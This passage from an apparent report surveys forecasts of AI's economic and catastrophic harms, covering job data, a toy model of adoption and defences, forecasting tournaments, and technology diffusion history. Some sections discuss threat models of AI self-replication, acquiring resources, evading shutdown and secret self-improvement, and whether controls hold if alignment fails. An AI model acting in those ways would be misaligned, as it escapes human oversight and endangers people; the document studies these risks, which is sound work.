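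Some of Manheim's evidence is weak. Manheim states without a source that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, which would mean that most of the workforce did. To look beyond farming and industry, Manheim asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations and their short-term effects, and it listed mostly benefits. Manheim then asked what Manheim openly calls a leading question, whether there was a "plausible case" that each had been bad for most people at first, and ChatGPT supplied one. Writing, for instance, may at first have helped rulers to tax people more than it helped anyone to read, but a plausible case doesn't measure how large either effect was.

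Manheim also names exceptions. Vaccines, sanitation and infection control brought lasting benefits almost immediately, and refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles may belong with them. Manheim argues that these technologies help their users directly, whereas technologies that change production or coordination mostly strengthen people who are already powerful. Power looms, for example, belonged to mill owners. Electricity fits this explanation less well because it transformed production but, as the same reader argued, also quickly benefited the people it reached. Manheim conceded that the case was arguable.

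AI could belong to both groups. A patient who gets a correct diagnosis from a chatbot benefits directly, while the same model may let an insurance company employ fewer clerks. Manheim is suitably cautious, giving two-to-one odds that if people in 2040 are enjoying a good future with superintelligence, they will widely agree that AI did more harm than good for some period before then. Two large transitions are a tiny sample in any case, and people disagree about which past changes belong in the comparison.

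### AI and jobs at the end of 2026

The American job market is the best current test of whether AI is repeating Engels' pause. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, a shortfall of 4 to 5 per cent. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off.

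The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend one chooses. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, calculated a shortfall of roughly 3 million jobs from the growth between 2015 and 2019, when employment in a similar group of industries rose by 1.9 per cent a year. Two estimates from the same institute therefore differ by a factor of two, and that difference is separate from the question of how much of the gap is due to AI.

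The report does not attribute all of the decline to AI. Interest rates also rose, and companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022 and had since fallen by 1.9 per cent. ChatGPT was released at the very end of that month, so it cannot have started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it.

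Comparing industries provides stronger evidence. According to Irwin and Brown, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Interest rates alone would not obviously lead employers to turn away beginners in particular. But industries that use a lot of AI, such as software, may also have hired most eagerly during the pandemic, and beginners are usually the easiest people to stop hiring.

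Axios reports that output in the main white-collar industries kept growing while employment shrank, so output per worker rose. This partly resembles Engels' pause, but in Engels' pause pay also lagged behind output for years, and a fall in hiring does not establish that pay has lagged this time.

If AI is responsible, the harm is easy to overlook. A graduate who never gets a first office job may take other work, so unemployment can stay low, and there is no incident for journalists to report. The loss could grow over time, because beginners learn from routine work. Kulveit and colleagues' point about training applies here, because a firm that stops hiring juniors in the expectation that AI will improve will have fewer experienced people later, whether or not AI does improve.

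Figures for total employment may also obscure which workers are harmed. In *Workforce in motion*, a projection by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They still expect about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) in declining occupations to need new ones, and only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two fifths of the job market, while most of the growing jobs could be in the better-paid two fifths. Judged by total employment, this could count as a success even if many of the people who lost the old jobs never got the new ones.

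The remedy depends on whether the loss of income or the loss of bargaining power matters more. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, argues that governments should aim for full employment and not rely on cash payments to people whose jobs disappear. He would use the gains from AI to pay for more work in care, education and public services. Cash could replace lost income, but workers who can choose between several employers can also demand better conditions. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this bargaining power.

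Hiring over the next few years should help show which explanation is right. As the pandemic's excess hiring becomes more distant, and if interest rates fall, companies should take on beginners again if those two factors caused the decline. If output keeps growing and the beginners' jobs do not return, AI becomes a much more likely cause.

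## How different assumptions produce different forecasts

The four views make different assumptions about how fast AI will spread, how soon defences will work, who will notice the damage and whether anyone can repair it. A small model can illustrate how much each assumption matters. Its numbers are made up, so only the comparisons between its results are useful.

### Fast and slow adoption

Suppose that a technology's harm in a given year equals:

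share of full adoption × share of harmful uses that succeed × 100 units

At full adoption and without defences, the technology does 100 units of harm a year, where a unit might be a thousand emptied bank accounts. Every harmful use succeeds through year 5. Defences then halve the success rate every year, to 50 per cent in year 6, 25 per cent in year 7, and so on.

In the fast case, adoption is 50 per cent in year 1 and 100 per cent from year 2. The technology causes 50 units of harm in the first year and 100 in each of the next four, which makes 450. The harm then halves each year, to 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, which adds another 100 and brings the total to 550.

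In the slow case, adoption rises by five percentage points a year. The first five years bring 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 units, or 75 in all. Later years add only 35, for a total of 110.

With the same technology and defences, fast adoption does five times as much harm as slow adoption, because over four fifths of the harm in the fast case happens before the defences start. The response lag also matters when adoption is slow. Delaying the defences by five years, to year 11, would triple the slow total to 335 and raise the fast total to 1,050.

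### Defences that respond to harm

A fixed starting date is unrealistic, because people often build defences only after something has gone wrong. If defences instead start the year after cumulative harm reaches 75 units, the fast case reaches that level in year 2, defences start in year 3, and total harm falls from 550 to 250. The slow case reaches 75 units in year 5, so defences still start in year 6 and the total remains 110. Fast adoption still does a little over twice as much harm as slow adoption, but the gap is smaller because people learn sooner. A forecaster who assumes that the response will take a fixed number of years may therefore exaggerate the danger of rapid diffusion.

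This holds only if the people who could act notice the harm. Suppose they notice a fifth of it, because the victims are scattered or powerless. Actual harm must then reach 375 units before defences start. That takes until year 5 in the fast case, and the total goes back up to 550. In the slow case it takes until year 12, and the total rises from 110 to 460. Slow adoption gives little protection in this scenario, because the harm goes on much longer before anyone responds.

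### A single irreversible event

The same calculation can be done for a harm that can happen only once, such as human extinction. In place of the yearly harm, assume the event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year at full adoption and without defences. Lower adoption and better defences reduce that chance in proportion, and defences again start in year 6. The chance that the event ever happens is then about 5.4 per cent in the fast case and 1.1 per cent in the slow case.

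The ratio is still about five to one, but nobody can learn from the event itself. Defences in year 6 would have to come from foresight, or from smaller accidents that happened to give the right warning. If people waited for the event before building defences, its chance of happening within 50 years would be about 39 per cent with fast adoption and 33 per cent with slow adoption, so slow adoption helps little against an irreversible harm unless people use the extra time to prepare.

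| Assumption | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Defences start in year 6 | 550 units | 110 units |
| Defences start the year after harm reaches 75 units | 250 units | 110 units |
| The same, but people notice only a fifth of the harm | 550 units | 460 units |
| Irreversible event, defences start in year 6 | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Irreversible event, no defences for 50 years | 39% | 33% |

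### Where the four views fit

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, visible early harms and institutions that react to them. These assumptions give a total of 110. Their proposals for incident reporting and whistleblower protection are meant to make sure that people notice the harm. If those proposals failed, the total could still be 460, even with slow diffusion.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster adoption, at least by AI companies, governments and armed forces. But the danger it fears most can come from a system that only one company uses, so the model would need to use something like the share of important decisions AI controls instead of adoption.

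Bostrom's "easy nukes" belong with the irreversible events. If one person in ten million is a willing attacker, even 5 per cent adoption would give 40 attackers worldwide access. If no defence exists, the share of attempts that succeed stays at 100 per cent.

The theories about organisations and power explain why people might notice only a fifth of the harm. They also give reasons to doubt the model's assumption that adoption and defence are independent. In gradual disempowerment, wider adoption reduces people's ability to respond. In a polycrisis, past harm weakens the defences against future harm. Adoption could also strengthen defences, because defenders can use the technology too.

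### An experiment in disagreement

In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament on risks to humanity, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) disagreed sharply about AI and hardly persuaded each other. This may be because they had not spent long enough on each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents explain each other's views and look together for evidence that would change their minds.

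Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. Nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. This meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

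The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had barely moved. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI after the release of GPT-4, which is evidence about society's response rather than the technology.

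The final medians differ by a factor of about 170, which shows that careful people can understand an argument and still reject it. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed, so the gap is not evidence of how common either view is.

The two groups also framed the problem differently. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while some of the concerned participants argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If catastrophe requires five independent steps, each with an even chance of happening, its probability is about 3 per cent. If survival requires five independent safeguards that each have a 90 per cent chance of working, the probability of catastrophe is about 41 per cent. A forecaster who considers only one of these chains may therefore settle much of the answer before estimating any probabilities, because both sets of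 numbers can look reasonable.

### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

The question that did most to narrow the gap between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by the end of 2030, that leading AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair of opponents, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5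 per cent and Blake's only to 0.22 per cent, so they would disagree more. If METR did not find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 per cent and Blake's would hardly change. Both thought such a finding unlikely, so on average they could expect the answer to narrow the gap between them by about one percentage point, or 5 per cent.

Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from worried people becoming less worried if nothing happens. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if METR found these abilities, but gave that only a 1 per cent chance. The escapes that Aaronson describes are relevant but do not settle the question, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities.

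Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any one of the near-term questions could explain only about 5 to 10 per cent of the disagreement. They did not ask how people would react if several of these events happened together, so the combined effect could be larger. The effect of each question is small partly because a consistent forecast equals the average of the forecasts a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose forecast is now 0.1 per cent therefore cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it to 1 per cent.

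Two people can disagree widely about AI risk even when the answer to a single question would greatly reduce their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who agree that AI will very probably cause extinction if it transforms the economy by 2030, and very probably won't otherwise. Alice thinks such a transformation very unlikely and puts the risk at 1 per cent, while Bob thinks it quite likely and puts the risk at 40 per cent. By 2030 they would know whether the transformation had happened, and would almost entirely agree. The experiment found no question that worked like this for the real participants. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people would already disagree less if such a question existed, but the example shows that this isn't always true.

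Concerned and sceptical participants made very different forecasts of economic growth, but this did not explain their disagreement about AI risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2 per cent. When asked how such growth would affect the risk, ten participants said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Whether AI will transform the economy may therefore have little to do with how dangerous it is.

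The groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. Both gave a 5 per cent chance that most experts would accept a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 2 per cent, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. Sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. For each group, the most informative near-term question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That could be a sensible way to learn from better-informed colleagues, but each group could also wait for the other's experts to change their minds without learning much itself.

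### Disagreement about when

Despite their different headline figures, the two groups made similar forecasts of AI's capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

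The sceptics attributed the four-century difference to the tasks that would still need people, the difficulty of building capable robots and the time that adoption takes. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, perhaps because it cost too much or because people had decided against it. The concerned group put the chance at 4 per cent. The sceptics' arguments on these points are much like Narayanan and Kapoor's.

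Although the sceptics expected slow change, they still put the chance of at least one severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, against the concerned group's 40 per cent. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a very large fall in well-being. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it afterwards. Similarly, the irreversible event in the model becomes likely if a small yearly chance continues for long enough.

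These dates rested on different starting assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. Events by 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point is better.

The experiment was small, participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions, and it took place in 2023, before most of the current evidence about AI existed. Track records do not yet favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament.

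### Capability, diffusion and takeoff

Sarma and colleagues divide the disagreements about advanced AI into three cruxes, which they call capability, diffusion and takeoff. A person can hold almost any combination of positions on them.

Forecasts of AI capabilities depend largely on whether forecasters think developers can reach artificial general intelligence by giving existing designs more computing power and data, or think they need new ideas. LeCun, for example, argues that language models lack an internal model of how the world works and cannot plan properly. Some sceptics go further and doubt that present systems could invent the designs that would replace them. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when a single training run costs $10 billion or more. Success on problems unlike anything in the training data would be better evidence that existing designs are enough than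 higher scores on familiar kinds of test, which both sides expect.

The diffusion crux is how quickly such AI would change the economy once it existed. This is the hardest of the three to settle by waiting. If AI has only small effects on productivity today, diffusion could be slow, or a large change could be in its normal early stage. People who expect very capable AI to solve its own adoption problems can also argue that today's AI doesn't test their view. Users' own reports may mislead too. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI coding tools have improved much since then, but the trial is still a good reason to measure the effects directly.

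Takeoff is the speed at which AI would improve after reaching human level, and disagreements about it are partly about whether outsiders would notice the improvement in time to respond. Definitions vary. Bostrom measures takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one. Even that would require the economy to grow by about 19 per cent a year, far faster than it has ever grown. Someone who expects a "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense can therefore expect more upheaval than an economist outside this debate.

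Takeoff and diffusion can also happen at different speeds. If takeoff is fast and diffusion is slow, AI improves enormously inside a few laboratories while shops and hospitals carry on as before. The economy can still change a great deal during a slow takeoff if each modest improvement spreads almost at once.

The most direct evidence about takeoff would be the share of AI research that AI does. Sarma and colleagues warn that a rising share may not mean faster progress, because research may be getting harder and companies may need the extra help just to maintain their current pace. The companies hold most of the useful data, such as records of whether a person or an AI wrote each change to their code.

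The model's 100 units are the most harm the technology can do in a year, and takeoff would raise that figure. If it doubled every year from year 6, defences that halve the share of successful attacks each year would only keep annual harm constant, and total harm would grow without limit.

None of the three cruxes concerns how good the defences are, which is unsurprising since Sarma and colleagues are mainly interested in when advanced AI will arrive. But in the model, defences affect the total at least as much as adoption does. Two people could agree about capability, diffusion and takeoff and still make very different forecasts of harm if only one of them trusted governments and security engineers.

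### Strong AGI as the dividing line

In July 2025, people from the two best-known camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of shared views by Narayanan and Kapoor and by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had written *AI 2027* with others. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft.

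Both camps accept that AI will be a more or less normal technology until strong AGI exists. By strong AGI they mean AI that can do virtually every mental task that top humans can do, faster and more cheaply. It would learn, adapt to new situations, work alone and coordinate with other AI systems at least as well as the best people do. Until then, when AI automates one task, the people who did it can usually move to another, and when AI speeds up one part of research, some other part becomes the bottleneck.

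Both camps also accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. It could move to new tasks faster than displaced workers could, so the usual reason to expect new jobs would no longer hold. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. This gives their thesis a much clearer test than the four stages do.

They don't expect to face that test soon. They think developers cannot create strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think AI will more likely than not automate AI research and reach strong AGI within a decade. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, two to four years later than their medians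 when they published *AI 2027*.

Both camps thought AI could soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They disagreed about how much the benchmarks matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can get top marks on a programming benchmark without being able to replace a programmer. The *AI 2027* group accepts that there is a gap between benchmark scores and practical ability but thinks it is smaller, and treats some benchmarks as good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

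One prediction that both camps made in the Asterisk statement already looks doubtful. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. A year after the statement, Mowshowitz reports, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, although Claude did not do so independently, since Alpöge took part. If the prediction fails, that would count against both camps, but faster progress than expected would be easier to reconcile with *AI 2027*.

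They also agreed on many policies. Both camps think nobody should give current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They think developers should have to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and governments should hire people who understand the technology. Both regard wide use of AI as generally good, partly because it helps defenders to learn. Both also think rapid self-improvement in secret could be catastrophic, though only one camp expects self-improvement to be rapid.

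Narayanan and Kapoor want controls that work even if alignment fails, and so do Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. The two camps' most important remaining disagreement about safety is whether existing defences of this kind would still work as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to help manage more capable AI, whereas Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

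In a variation on the model, adoption follows the slow case for five years, then jumps to 100 per cent in year 6 because strong AGI has arrived. Until the jump, adoption and harm are the same as in the slow case, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by measuring them. The total harm is 175 units if the defences that start in year 6 work against strong AGI, and 675 if they don't and people take another five years to develop defences that do. Testing whether safeguards still work against each new generation of models is therefore more useful than collecting another year of adoption figures, although even a long run of successes against weaker systems could not prove that the safeguards would work against strong AGI.

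## How fast technologies spread, and whether AI spreads faster

In the simple model of harm, adoption took two years in the fast case and twenty in the slow one. Real technologies vary more. Some reached most of their users within a few years, and others took over a century just to arrive in many countries. Where AI falls in that range depends largely on what counts as adoption.

### Why adoption follows an S-shaped curve

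In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people into five groups by when they adopt something new. The first 2.5 per cent are innovators, who can cope with a failed experiment. The next 13.5 per cent are early adopters, whose example others follow. The early majority and the late majority come next, with 34 per cent each, and the laggards are the last 16 per cent. These sizes are a convention that Rogers took from a bell curve. The total share of people who have adopted the technology follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelling off.

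The economist Zvi Griliches had found the same shape in 1957, when he studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the formula for such a curve. In simpler notation it is:

share of adopters in year t = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling, the share of people who will ever adopt. b sets the speed of adoption, and a sets when it takes off. If b is 1, adoption takes about 4.4 years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling, and twice as long if b is 0.5.

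Griliches fitted a separate adoption curve to each region and found that farmers switched faster where hybrid seed raised their profits more. Most of the switch in Iowa took about four years. Farmers in Alabama started much later, partly because seed companies had to breed a different hybrid for each area and began with the richest markets. Slow adoption therefore didn't necessarily mean that farmers were ignorant or conservative. The same reasoning applies to harmful uses. A tool that makes fraud more profitable, for example, should spread quickly among fraudsters even if hospitals hesitate to use it.

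In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, proposed a model of why the curve bends:

new adopters this year = (p + q × share who have already adopted) × number who have not

Here p is the chance that someone adopts in a given year without influence from other users, for instance because of an advertisement. The number q measures how much the chance of adopting rises as other people adopt.

Suppose there are 1,000 households, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4. In year 1, 20 households adopt. In year 2, each remaining household's chance of adopting rises to 2.8 per cent, and 27 of the remaining 980 adopt. The number of new adopters peaks at about 110 in year 9, when the total passes half of all households, and then falls because few households are left. Suppose instead that a product gets heavy publicity but people hardly copy one another, so that p is 0.2 and q is 0.1. Then 200 households adopt in year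 1 and 176 in year 2, and the number falls every year after that. In both cases, the first year's result depends only on p, because there are no earlier users to copy.

Economists have a rival explanation for the S-curve, in which adopters differ from one another and do not need to copy anyone. Large firms may adopt first because they gain most, and smaller ones follow as the price falls. The two explanations have different implications for AI. Publicity will speed up adoption if firms are slow because they have not heard how useful AI is, but if they are slow because AI is not yet profitable for them, only a better or cheaper product will.

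Rogers's and Bass's models also assume that people who adopt a technology never abandon it. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) combine diffusion with investment in a mathematical model and find that too much of either can produce chaotic booms and busts. The result is theoretical, but it illustrates how the use of a technology can fall as well as rise.

A more basic limitation is that these curves count adopters but not how much each one uses the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the S-curve no longer fits once the measure includes the amount of use.

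### Why electricity took forty years to pay off

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the same had been true of electricity.

New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to a History News Network article on David's paper, there was little evidence in 1900 that electricity was making business more efficient. In 1899 electricity lit only 3 per cent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that steam still supplied about 80 per cent of that power around 1900. By 1929 electric motors supplied 78 per cent.

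A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked several floors around the engine and put machines where the shafts could reach them, even if the work then had to travel back and forth. The buildings had to be strong enough to hold the shafts, and the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use.

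At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's argument, reports that this gained them almost nothing. The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own small motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Devine found that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same labour and capital.

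Owners put off replacing their old factories because they still worked. David, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, blamed the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) adds that the change required not only new buildings but also new skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits of mind, which typically take decades to put in place.

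David and Wright (1999), in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, calculate that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. Growth accelerated in nearly every major industry, which suggests a shared cause such as electricity, although the First World War had also changed much else.

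David expected computers to follow a similar path but did not think the gains were guaranteed. Firms might waste years on "blind alleys", and the new technology might disrupt older businesses before it helped anyone. He also described a forecasting mistake he called "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness. Enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead, and when progress disappoints them, other people dismiss the technology altogether.

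Mill owners were slow to electrify partly because they had to abandon expensive buildings. A law firm that subscribes to a chatbot scraps nothing, so this cause of delay should be much weaker for AI. But the firm still has to decide who checks the chatbot's work, what junior lawyers should do and who is liable for mistakes. These decisions are more like redesigning the factory than buying the motor.

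### How long technologies took to arrive

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They inferred each arrival date from the growth in the technology's use, which is steep at first and flattens later. They dated the invention of steam and motor ships to a 1788 patent, and estimated that these ships reached the United States in 1813, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

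Countries adopted technologies an average of 47 years after their invention, a figure Comin and Hobijn (2010) revised to 45 in the published version. Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries. Lags had been shrinking for two centuries, since long before computers, and a technology invented a decade later than another had a lag about 4.3 years shorter. The method is rough. Nearly a third of the estimates dated a country's adoption of a technology to more than ten years before its invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded them.

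Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent ones, and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning cotton | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

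The trend partly reflects when the data end. The figures for 4G stop in 2023, so the average excludes countries that adopt it later, which would raise it. For 4G, Fink and colleagues also counted everyone covered by a network, whether or not they own a phone. Recent green technologies do not fit the trend well, since solar power took 56 years and electric cars took 37.

A technology can reach a country early without being used heavily there. On average, developing economies used the technologies that had reached them about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies did. Among technologies from before 1990, the newer ones arrived sooner but had a wider gap in use. AI has one of the shortest arrival lags in history, because a chatbot becomes available in most countries on the day of its release, but we can infer little from that alone about how much people will use it.

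The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that depth of use also decides which countries become powerful. Sarma and colleagues summarise his book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), as arguing that past shifts in power favoured the country best able to spread a technology through its economy, not necessarily the one that pioneered it. Around 1900, for instance, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers and spread new machine tools through more industries. If Ding is right, governments have less reason to race for the first powerful AI system and more reason to train people to use AI. But his theory concerns economic strength over decades, and a cyberweapon could change the military balance while only one army had it.

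### The chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is misleading to compare ChatGPT's early growth with that of older apps. People who think AI is spreading at record speed often share a chart of this comparison, in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix. But a chatbot is useful to its first user, unlike a social network, which is of little use until one's friends join. Spotify initially required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription for a small catalogue. Other apps have grown as fast as ChatGPT, including Threads, which turned out to be "something of a dud".

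The larger problem is that two months is too short for a firm to change how it works, though it was long enough for curious people to try a free and heavily publicised product. In Bass's terms, the chart mostly measures p. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 to 200 million users. The first two months were therefore a poor guide to later growth, but so was the slow year, because use grew quickly afterwards.

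They also found that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. This is strong evidence that people can have access to a technology without using it. It is weaker evidence that people change slowly, because use of the thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, without users having to learn anything.

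Figures for professional use need similar care. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes their notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The AI Futures Project cited a different study, in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The gap suggests that the results depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

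Narayanan and Kapoor think there is a good reason AI still feels faster than earlier technologies. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and websites multiplied. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people usually decide not to use them.

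### What the figures showed by the end of 2026

The best early measurement of AI use is a US survey from August 2024 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. About 40 per cent of adults under 65 had used generative AI, which produces text or images, but workers used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. People who think AI is spreading unusually fast can cite the share of adults who have used it, while those who doubt this can cite the small share of working hours.

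More people use AI now, and they appear to value it more. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption at 53 per cent three years after ChatGPT's release, well ahead of the personal computer and the internet at the same age. It dates the personal computer from the IBM PC in 1981 and the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995. This comparison is fairer than the chart of ChatGPT's first two months because it covers years. But a household in 1981 had to buy an expensive machine, while most people who try a chatbot already own a phone or computer. AI's lead is therefore partly due to the earlier, slower spread of the technologies it relies on.

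Even the number of users is uncertain. Surveys found that the share of American adults using generative AI rose from 48 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent in early 2026. Microsoft, which tracks use through its own software, put the American share at 28.3 per cent in late 2025. That ranked the United States 24th, behind the United Arab Emirates at 64 per cent and Singapore at 61. American companies make many of the best models, but by Ding's reasoning the low ranking should worry the American government more than a Chinese model that is nearly as good.

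Researchers estimated how much AI matters to its users by asking Americans how much money they would want to give it up for a month. The median answer rose from $3.40 in 2025 to $11.40 in 2026, and the average rose from $98 to $125. The 2026 average is about eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly, while at least half would give it up for a month for $11.40 or less.

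Among firms, AI use is also more wide than deep. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88 per cent of respondents worked for organisations that used AI in at least one part of the business, up from 78 per cent in 2024. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were much rarer. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10 per cent of respondents reported using them at scale, although the figure reached 24 per cent for software engineering in technology companies. The survey predates the far more capable agents of late 2026.

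AI revenue has grown faster than any count of users. Stanford HAI reports that by early 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $19 billion. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Spending on that scale implies that some customers use AI very heavily, but it doesn't measure how many do or whether they have reorganised their work.

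Productivity should have risen if firms had reorganised widely, but the evidence is mixed. A study of 12,000 European firms linked AI to a 4 per cent gain in output per worker, while a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries found wide adoption but little effect on productivity so far. American productivity grew by 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. By the third quarter of 2026 it was growing at 2.1 per cent, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

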